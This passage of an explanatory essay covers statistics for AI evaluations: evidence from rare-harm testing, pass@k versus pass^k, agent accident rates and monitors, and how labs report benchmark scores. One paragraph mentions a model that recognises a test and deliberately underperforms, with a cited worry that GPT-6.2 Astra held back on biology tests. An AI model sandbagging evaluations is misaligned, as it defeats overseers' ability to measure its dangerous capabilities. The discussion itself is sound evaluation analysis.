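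Rare harms are much harder to rule out. Kaur measures the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under a higher harm rate divided by its probability under a lower one. For harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, finding no harm on 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, gives a ratio of 0.77. Someone who had considered the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance.

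Larger tests help, but only up to a point. If the higher failure rate is below about 1 in 72,000 and the lower rate is half that, even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot halve the odds of the higher rate against the lower. Kaur also examined eight sets of safety tests and found them large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

In Kaur's comparison, a clean result and a single harmful output on 520 prompts both favor a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1%. A model with the higher rate would produce about five harmful outputs on average, and one with the lower rate about three. A single harmful output is fewer than either, so it favors the lower rate. The clean result favors it more strongly, with 1.4 times as much evidence as the single harmful output.

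If the question is whether a model can produce a certain harmful output at all, one success that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that it can. Failures are weak evidence that it can't, because a model that produces the output only rarely would usually fail too. This difference is the best reason to look for a single success in tests of dangerous abilities.

A test that better separates safe from unsafe models can provide more evidence than a longer test. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a skilled team gets harmful behavior from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed test set that draws harmful responses from the unsafe model on 0.1% of prompts and from the safe one on 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide as much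 evidence. If the team succeeded against the safe model 85% of the time instead of 10%, one failure would reduce the odds by only a third. A high attack success rate alone therefore doesn't make a test informative, though in practice nobody knows these rates exactly.

The calculations also assume that attempts are approximately independent. A model that recognizes a test and deliberately underperforms could fail every attempt for the same reason, so more attempts would add little evidence. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that GPT-6.2 Astra may have held back on its biology tests. He quotes OpenAI's finding that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra did, but he presents no direct evidence that it held back.

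### Rare accidents

The pass@k formula also gives the chance of at least one accident, with a harmful action in place of a correct answer. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful on any task, such as deleting a customer's files. The chance of at least one accident in 1,000 tasks is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or 9.5%. It rises to 63% in 10,000 tasks and over 99.99% in 100,000, where the average number of accidents is ten.

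Pass@k requires fewer assumptions for accidents than for attacks, because an accident can happen without anyone wanting it, recognizing it or selecting it from a set of attempts. Here k is the number of tasks the agent will carry out, which can be very large for a popular product.

This formula also works with an average rate if each task is a new random draw from the same mix, but not for repeated attempts at one problem. An individual customer's mix of tasks may be different. If all the accidents happen on one unusual kind of task, a company that never uses the agent for it faces no risk, while one that does so every day could face a much higher risk than the average.

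Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal such a rare failure. An agent would have to complete about 30,000 tasks without a harmful action to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Preventing the harm may be easier than measuring it. If a monitor has a 99% chance of blocking each harmful action, independently of the others, the chance of an accident in 10,000 tasks falls from 63% to 1%. A monitor that always misses the same kind of mistake would give much less protection to someone whose tasks often trigger that mistake.

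### What system cards report

A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. The biology results that Mowshowitz quotes from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 include both best-case and typical measures. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards. Experts used the model to prepare reports, which graders scored. No report from this or earlier exercises scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task was impossible within 16 hours without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 did.

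The highest feasibility score fits a claim about misuse, because an attacker would want the best plan available. But it comes from a limited number of reports, and more teams could produce a higher score. The participants' answers describe how useful the model was to a typical user, not whether any plan would work.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a first for the company, and gave GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol the same rating. The exploits that InfoQ describes are evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do at least sometimes. A few verified successes are enough to support that claim, even without a success rate. Bio-Probe measures how good the model's predictions are across a set of experiments. A high score would suggest that the model is a better guide to which experiments to try, but it would not show that the model could produce a dangerous result.

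A score also needs a threshold to support a decision. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the company's higher risk level for biology, but he asks what result would have. He calls such marginal judgments "a function of vibes". That is harsh, since expert judgment is hard to avoid when the real experiment would be dangerous. Success is easier to check for cyberattacks, so a developer could specify the type of attacker, the number of attempts allowed and an unacceptable chance of success before testing.

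The institute's report on Mythos Preview is a useful model for reporting results. It gives the number of attempts, the number of complete takeovers, the average progress and the token limit, and its chart shows the spread between the worst and best runs. Readers can use those details to calculate the score for the attacker who concerns them, as long as k is no larger than the number of attempts reported.

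## Which score supports a claim about a product

A customer who asks a model a question usually gets one answer, at the settings and price the seller offers. The default score for a product is therefore pass@1, measured at those settings and published with that price.

Pass^k is a better guide when the product repeats a task and nobody checks each result. A sensible k is the number of runs between checks. If an agent compiles a sales report every weekday and a manager reviews all five on Friday, the relevant score is pass^5. An agent with a 90% success rate gets all five reports right in 59% of weeks, while an agent with a 99% success rate does so in 95% of weeks.

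Pass@k supports a claim about a product only if the user can check several candidates quickly. Suppose a programmer needs 30 minutes to write a fix and 10 minutes to review one that a model suggests. Reviewing suggestions until one is right takes 10/p minutes on average, where p is the model's success rate, so the model saves time only if p is above a third. At a success rate of 20%, pass@10 is 89%, but reviewing would take the programmer 50 minutes on average, longer than writing the fix. If good tests can check the suggestions in a few seconds, the same model is well worth using.

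### Choosing between pass@k and pass^k

Anthropic's January 2026 guidance bases the choice of score on what the product needs. It recommends pass@k for tools where one success matters and pass^k for agents that have to be consistent, especially those that deal with customers. For coding, Anthropic is often most interested in pass@1, even though code is easier to check than most kinds of work.

The advice on pass@k should also require that someone can identify the successful attempt, which the patient asking about two drugs could not do.

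Customer service sometimes calls for pass@1 rather than pass^k. Schmid (2025), in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, describes an airline's agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. Its pass@3 is 97% and its pass^3 is 34.3%. Pass@1 is the right score for estimating how many requests will need human staff, although Schmid suggests that pass^k can help with this. About 300 of every 1,000 requests will fail, however the failures are distributed. Pass^3 matters more to a customer who makes the same kind of request three times and will leave if one goes wrong.

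Pass^k applies when a customer repeats the same request. If the requests are all different, and resemble k tasks drawn at random from a benchmark, the chance that all of them succeed is pass@1 raised to the power k, which can be far below pass^k. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, GPT-6 Astra had roughly a 47% chance of completing the same task 20 times in a row, but a 0.002% chance of completing 20 tasks drawn at random.

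### "Mostly bunk"

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, is much less willing than Anthropic to accept pass@k. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, he imagines a 20-sided die that passes when it lands on one particular face. The die passes 5% of the time, yet its pass@100 is 99.4%. He argues that a fairly low k can make almost anything look good, and he wants people to use pass@k rarely and justify it every time.

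He is right about advertising. A customer who reads "99.4%" will expect something that nearly always works, and this die nearly always fails.

The die comparison is weaker as an objection to the score itself. A die has the same chance on every roll, whereas a larger k does not help with problems that a model never solves, such as the CodeContests problems for the Pythia models. Fixing k in advance also stops a developer from raising it until the result looks good. A pass@k score can therefore still be useful, but a seller who quotes one should tell the buyer who will check the attempts and what the checking will cost.

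### What developers can learn from pass@k

A developer can use pass@k to look for improvements that a customer can't use yet. The difference between pass@n and the accuracy of the selected answer is the most that a better selector could gain from the same n attempts. Training may also turn a rare success into a common one.

An example comes from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same conditions as the human contestants, including a limit of 50 submissions per problem. Submitting 50 attempts at random would have earned 156 points on average. OpenAI instead chose the 50 using the contest's public tests, model-written tests and a learned scoring function, and the system earned 213 points, which put it in the 49th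 percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it earned 362 points, above the threshold for a gold medal.

Only the 213-point score was achieved under contest rules. The 362-point score gave OpenAI a reason to work on selection, because the model's attempts already included much better solutions. Some of the difference may come from solutions outside the pool from which OpenAI chose the 50, which a better selector could not have recovered.

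Developers also track pass@k during training. Meta reports in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that pass@1 and pass@16 both rose steadily on the training problems during reinforcement learning. It concludes that training made the model more reliable without making its reasoning less varied. This is reasonable evidence for budgets of up to 16 attempts, but a chart that stops at 16 could miss a reversal like the one Yue and colleagues found at larger k.

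A pass@k of zero can point to a fault in the test. In Anthropic's experience, when a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. By that standard, the 93 tasks in *APEX-Accounting* that no model passed are worth checking for faults, even though the benchmark is hard by design.

The useful score changes as a product matures. When an agent has learned to do a task well, Anthropic moves the task into a regression suite, a set of tests that the agent should pass nearly every time. The task is then used to check that the agent still does it reliably, rather than whether it can do it at all.

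### When the product makes several attempts itself

Some products generate several drafts and return one answer. For these, an attempt is one run of the whole product, however many drafts it generates. The accuracy of best-of-n or majority voting is the product's true pass@1 if the selector is part of the product and the seller states the cost of all the drafts. To measure such a product's pass^k, an evaluator would run the whole product k times.

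Several companies now sell modes that reason in parallel. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* attributes the Deep Think mode's high scores to exploring several hypotheses at once, and Google offers the mode to its Ultra subscribers. In Meta's Contemplating mode for Muse Spark, several agents reason in parallel. It scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. Meta compares it with Deep Think and GPT Pro, which is fairer than comparing it with other models' ordinary modes.

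The score still applies only to Contemplating mode. According to *Life After Llama*, the testing company Artificial Analysis measured Muse Spark at 39.9% on the same exam in Thinking mode. Some of the 18-point gap may come from differences in the tests, such as the tools available. Contemplating mode was still rolling out when Meta announced its score, so 39.9% was the better guide for users who didn't yet have that mode.

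#### Accuracy and cost in one example

OpenAI published three scores for o1 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. For each score, dividing the number of attempts by the accuracy gives the attempts needed per correct answer.

| Method | Correct | Attempts per question | Attempts per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 74.4% | 1 | 1.3 |
| Majority vote | 83.3% | 64 | 77 |
| Highest score from a learned scoring function | 93% | 1,000 | about 1,080 |

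For any model, a single attempt gives the lowest cost per correct answer, because n attempts cost n times as much but are at most n times as likely to include a success. A buyer who cared only about cost per correct answer would have no reason to pay for a fixed batch of attempts.

Buyers pay for extra attempts because wrong answers also cost them money. Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents, an invented price, and each wrong answer costs L dollars. On average, a single attempt then costs 0.10 + 0.256L dollars, and the vote costs 6.40 + 0.167L. The vote is cheaper if L is more than about $71. The best of 1,000 is cheaper than the vote only if L is about $1,000 or more.

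A customer could reproduce the majority-vote result by asking the model the same question 64 times and taking the most common answer. Reproducing the 93% score also requires the scoring function, so that score describes a product only if the product includes the function.

### Grok 3 and the vote of 64

The best-known argument over such scores began in February 2025. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports that Grok 3 (Think) scored 93.3% on that year's AIME with the company's "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". Cons@64 is the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 attempts. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the scores behind the argument.

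| Model | One attempt | Vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | none given |

An OpenAI employee objected that people were comparing the two Grok scores in the last column with o3-mini's score from a single attempt. With one attempt each, o3-mini scored higher than both Grok models. Grok 3 mini also beat Grok 3 on one attempt but lost to it on the vote.

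Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had followed OpenAI's own practice. OpenAI had shown single-attempt and consensus scores together, but Data Phoenix points out that it did so to make a different argument. OpenAI's chart showed o3-mini (high) with one attempt beating the older o1 (medium) with 64 attempts. Such a comparison is sound because the model with fewer attempts still won. The comparison of Grok 3 with o3-mini gave the extra attempts to the model that came out ahead, so it can't show which model is better.

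The single-attempt scores don't fully settle the matter. The 86.6% is an average over the year's two exam papers of 15 questions each, so a lead of 9.3 points is about three questions. Others in the argument said, with some justification, that no comparison is fair unless it includes the computing budgets. One reasoning model can write far more text per attempt than another, so two pass@1 scores can also come from very different amounts of computing.

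xAI told users to press a Think button to get the model's reasoning. Unless that button ran 64 attempts and took a vote, the 77.3% score was closer to what users could expect on such problems.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 had used a clearer format, with solid bars for single attempts and a shaded extension for majority votes among 64 attempts. A table also listed the two scores in separate rows, so readers could see that the ranking sometimes depended on which score was used. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, o1 beat o1-preview by 77.3% to 73.3% with one attempt but trailed it by 78.0% to 78.3% with the vote.

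### One agent or four

In July 2026, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models with a setting called ultra, which coordinates four parallel agents by default. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists the flagship model Sol in one column and Sol with ultra in another.

| Benchmark | Sol | Sol Ultra | Best score from another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding information on the web) | 90.4% | 92.2% | 88% |
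| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.8% | 91.9% | 88% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating security flaws) | 71.2% | 74.3% | none given |

The separate columns show what the extra agents contributed. The text of the announcement mixes the two kinds of score. It credits "GPT‑5.6 Sol" with a record 92.2% on BrowseComp, which is Sol Ultra's score in the table, but gives the one-agent score of 71.2% for SEC-Bench Pro.

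The BrowseComp record doesn't depend on ultra, since Sol's 90.4% with one agent was also the highest in the table. But ultra can greatly affect the size of a lead. On Terminal-Bench, Sol led the best Claude model by 0.8 points with one agent and by 3.9 points with four. OpenAI lists no multi-agent scores for its rivals, so the larger lead comes from comparing a team of agents with a model in its standard form.

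Ultra's agents coordinate, so they can divide a task among themselves instead of each attempting all of it. Ultra therefore isn't strictly best-of-four, and the scores can't be used to work out Sol's pass@4. The distinction doesn't matter to a customer who buys ultra and receives one result.

Whether the customer has access to ultra matters more. At launch, OpenAI offered it in ChatGPT Work to Pro and Enterprise subscribers, and in its coding product, Codex, to subscribers on Plus and above. The one-agent column therefore applied to a Plus subscriber using ChatGPT Work. OpenAI also ran its cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not reach either score on SEC-Bench Pro.

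OpenAI's charts plot scores against time for one and four agents, and also for 16 on BrowseComp and SEC-Bench Pro. More agents got better results sooner but used more tokens. The speed helps someone in a hurry, but cost per correct answer doesn't measure it. OpenAI rightly counts every agent's tokens in the cost, but it estimates both cost and time by simulation. It assumes fast service when estimating time and regular prices when estimating cost, so a customer may not be able to get that speed at that price.

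### A pass@8 among the single attempts

A score can mislead customers even when every model compared had the same number of attempts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports pass@1 scores for Gemini unless otherwise specified, and gives averages over four or eight runs for the mathematics, physics and chemistry olympiads. The exception is CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed matter theory problems, for which it reports pass@8 for all models.

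The results table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists the mode's 50.5% on CMT-Benchmark among the single-attempt scores, and the notes column for that row is blank. The next best model in the row is GPT-5.2, at 41.0%. Both had eight attempts per problem, so this is a fair comparison of their pass@8 scores.

A physicist who asks Deep Think each question only once could get correct answers much less than 50.5% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard for Deep Think, a pass@8 of 50.5% would mean a pass@1 of only 8.4%. If it always solved 50.5% of the problems and never solved the rest, its pass@1 would also be 50.5%. The true pass@1 could be anywhere in between, and GPT-5.2 could have a higher pass@1 than Deep Think.

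### What a published score should state

In September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models within a week. Marie (2026) noted in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that the published scores alone would make Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look like the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6. He complained that companies publish such scores with very little information about the software, prompts, tools and sampling behind them.

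Readers need seven pieces of information to interpret a score:

- **k**, the number of attempts that the score allows, and whether one of them or all of them must succeed.
- **n**, the number of attempts the evaluator made at each problem. In Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, for example, the scores on SWE-Bench Verified are for a single attempt, averaged over 15 attempts per problem, so k is 1 and n is 15.
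- **Settings**, including the model version, reasoning effort, tools, safeguards and surrounding software. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. After Anthropic fixed faults in the test and ran the model in less restrictive software, it scored 95%.
- **The selector**, if there was one, and whether customers get it too.
- **Access to hidden tests.** A selector that uses the grader's tests turns best-of-n into pass@n. Repeated submissions also give some access, because each one reveals whether an attempt passed.
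- **Cost**, meaning the price and waiting time for each answer the customer receives, with all discarded attempts and checks included.
- **Uncertainty**, as an interval that accounts for the number of problems, with a note of whether the score is an average or the best of several runs.

Independent testers already routinely publish some of this. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the number of questions, number of repeats, scoring method and tool use for each test. Artificial Analysis runs 657 office automation tasks once each and 100 questions about long documents five times each, so a reader can see that the result for a single automation task depends more on luck than the result for a single document question.

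A seller could report the whole list in a few lines by writing that a product answered 83% of 200 new questions correctly (95% interval 78% to 88%), with one run per question at the default settings. In each run, the product automatically made 16 attempts and took a majority vote, without access to the answer key. Each answer took 30 seconds and cost 40 cents.
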